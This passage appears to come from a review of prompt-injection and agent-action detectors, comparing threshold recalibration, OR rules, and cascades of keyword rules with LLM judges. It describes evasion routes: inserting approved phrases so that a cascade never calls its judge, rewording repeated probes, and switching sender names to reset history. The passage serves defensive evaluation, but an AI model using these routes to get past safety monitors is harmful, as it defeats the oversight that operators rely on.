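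Recalibration worked for Qwen because many of the attacks it missed scored not far below the threshold. It can't fix errors a detector makes with high confidence. Shire and Kim gave harmless prompts about security to a classifier trained on labelled injections. In one training run, 63% of the prompts scored 0.1 or lower and 32% scored 0.9 or higher. They tried every threshold for three such classifiers. Among the thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or more on ordinary test data, the lowest average false-positive rate on harmless prompts from public collections was still 23%.

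An operator can also keep both scorers and require more confidence from the second. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) did this for agent actions such as shell commands and database queries. In an earlier version, a judge reviewed every action that the rules hadn't blocked, and the system took the more severe verdict. This form of the OR rule raised the false-positive rate from 2.3% to 9.0%. In the new version, the judge can override a permissive verdict only if its stated confidence exceeds a threshold. On 630 test actions, the share of dangerous actions missed fell from 6.1% with rules alone to 0.9%, while the false-positive rate stayed at 2.1%.

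The confidence threshold may not explain all of the improvement. Yang also replaced the original judge, a DeepSeek model, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which flagged only 1.1% of the harmless actions when used alone. With the new judge, a plain OR rule would therefore have had a false-positive rate of at most 3.2%.

The pair also depended on rules that suited the data. On 189 actions from a separately built set, the rules flagged 22.4% of the harmless ones. The judge could only make verdicts stricter, so it could not remove these false alarms. The pair gave the right verdict on about 78% of the actions, compared with about 85% for the judge alone.

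### What the first stage of a cascade may decide

Gosmar and Dahl let two text patterns flag messages on their own in the cascade because they expected those patterns to be precise. The patterns flagged 89 messages, and Gemma flagged all 89 too, including the harmless ones, so the cascade matched Gemma alone. With Qwen, the same patterns caught 15 more attacks but raised 12 more false alarms than Qwen alone. At least 12 of the 89 messages were therefore harmless, which puts the patterns' precision at 87% at most, no better than Gemma's 88%.

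The benefit was also small. The judge, Gemma, took more than nine seconds per message on a laptop, compared with well under a millisecond for the rules, but the cascade avoided only 9% of the judge calls. If 1% of messages were attacks, it would avoid about 3%, because the rules fire mostly on attacks and the judge would still have to check nearly all the harmless messages.

To save more, the first stage would have to clear harmless messages as well as flag attacks. An attacker could then get past the judge. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) tested a cascade of this kind on crypto investment advertisements. A keyword score decided whether each advertisement complied with a British regulatory principle, and a judge took over only when the score was between 0.4 and 0.6. Under the principle that advertisements must be "fair,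 clear and not misleading", the cascade was right on 94% of ordinary cases and the judge alone on 96%.

Sarkar then added approved phrases to advertisements that broke the principle. The judge alone was right on 92% of them and the cascade on none. The phrases had made the keyword scores wrong but high-confidence, so the cascade never ran the judge. The test was small, with 28 altered advertisements across two principles, but the cause is clear. The Sentinel cascade can't fail this way. Its text patterns can only flag messages, and the judge checks everything they miss, so the cascade's recall can't fall below the judge's.

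### Repeated questions in longer conversations

The behavioural check raised no false alarms on the 1,000 messages, but it could almost never have raised one, because nearly every conversation had only one message and the check needs at least two earlier messages from the same sender unless there is a burst. Gosmar and Dahl therefore also ran it on 100 synthetic conversations of 7 to 12 turns, half of them adversarial. They counted a conversation as flagged if any of its messages was flagged.

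| Type of conversation | Number | Flagged by rules | Flagged by behavioural check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: repeated probing | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Attack: burst of messages | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Attack: gradual escalation | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Attack: switching senders | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Harmless: long conversation | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless: repeated questions | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Under OR, where an alarm from either detector is enough, the two detectors caught all 50 adversarial conversations and flagged 25 of the 50 harmless ones. If their misses had been independent, they would have caught about 45 of the adversarial conversations. Instead, each caught everything the other missed, unlike the rules and Gemma on the single messages. Requiring both to fire would have removed every false alarm but caught only the 13 escalating conversations.

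All the false alarms came from people who had a good reason to repeat themselves. The check looks for sequences of four words that a message shares with at least two earlier messages from the same sender. At least two of the four words must be longer than three letters and not common function words. A shop customer who asks "When will my parcel arrive?" for the third time meets this condition with "will my parcel arrive", as does an attacker who asks "What is the admin password?" for the third time, with "is the admin password". The check treats the two alike because it detects repetition regardless of what the person is asking for.

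The same design makes some attacks easy to hide. If an attacker rewords the question each time, the new version may share no four-word sequence with the earlier ones. The check also keeps a separate history for each sender, so an attacker who continues under another name starts with an empty history. This is why the check missed all ten conversations in which the sender changed.

The perfect recall is less impressive than it looks because each detector flagged either all or none of the conversations of each type, which makes the test closer to six examples than to a hundred. The 957 messages also include 34 pairs with nearly the same wording. The 50% false-positive rate is also artificial, because it reflects how many of the harmless conversations contained repeated questions. An operator's rate would depend on how often customers ask the same thing three times, which is probably common when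 a parcel is late.

Gosmar and Dahl recommend passing the behavioural signal to the judge or the coordinator instead of letting it flag a conversation by itself. A judge could read the repeated question and see whether it concerns a parcel or a password. They didn't run either judge on the longer conversations, so it's unknown how many of the 25 false alarms this would remove.
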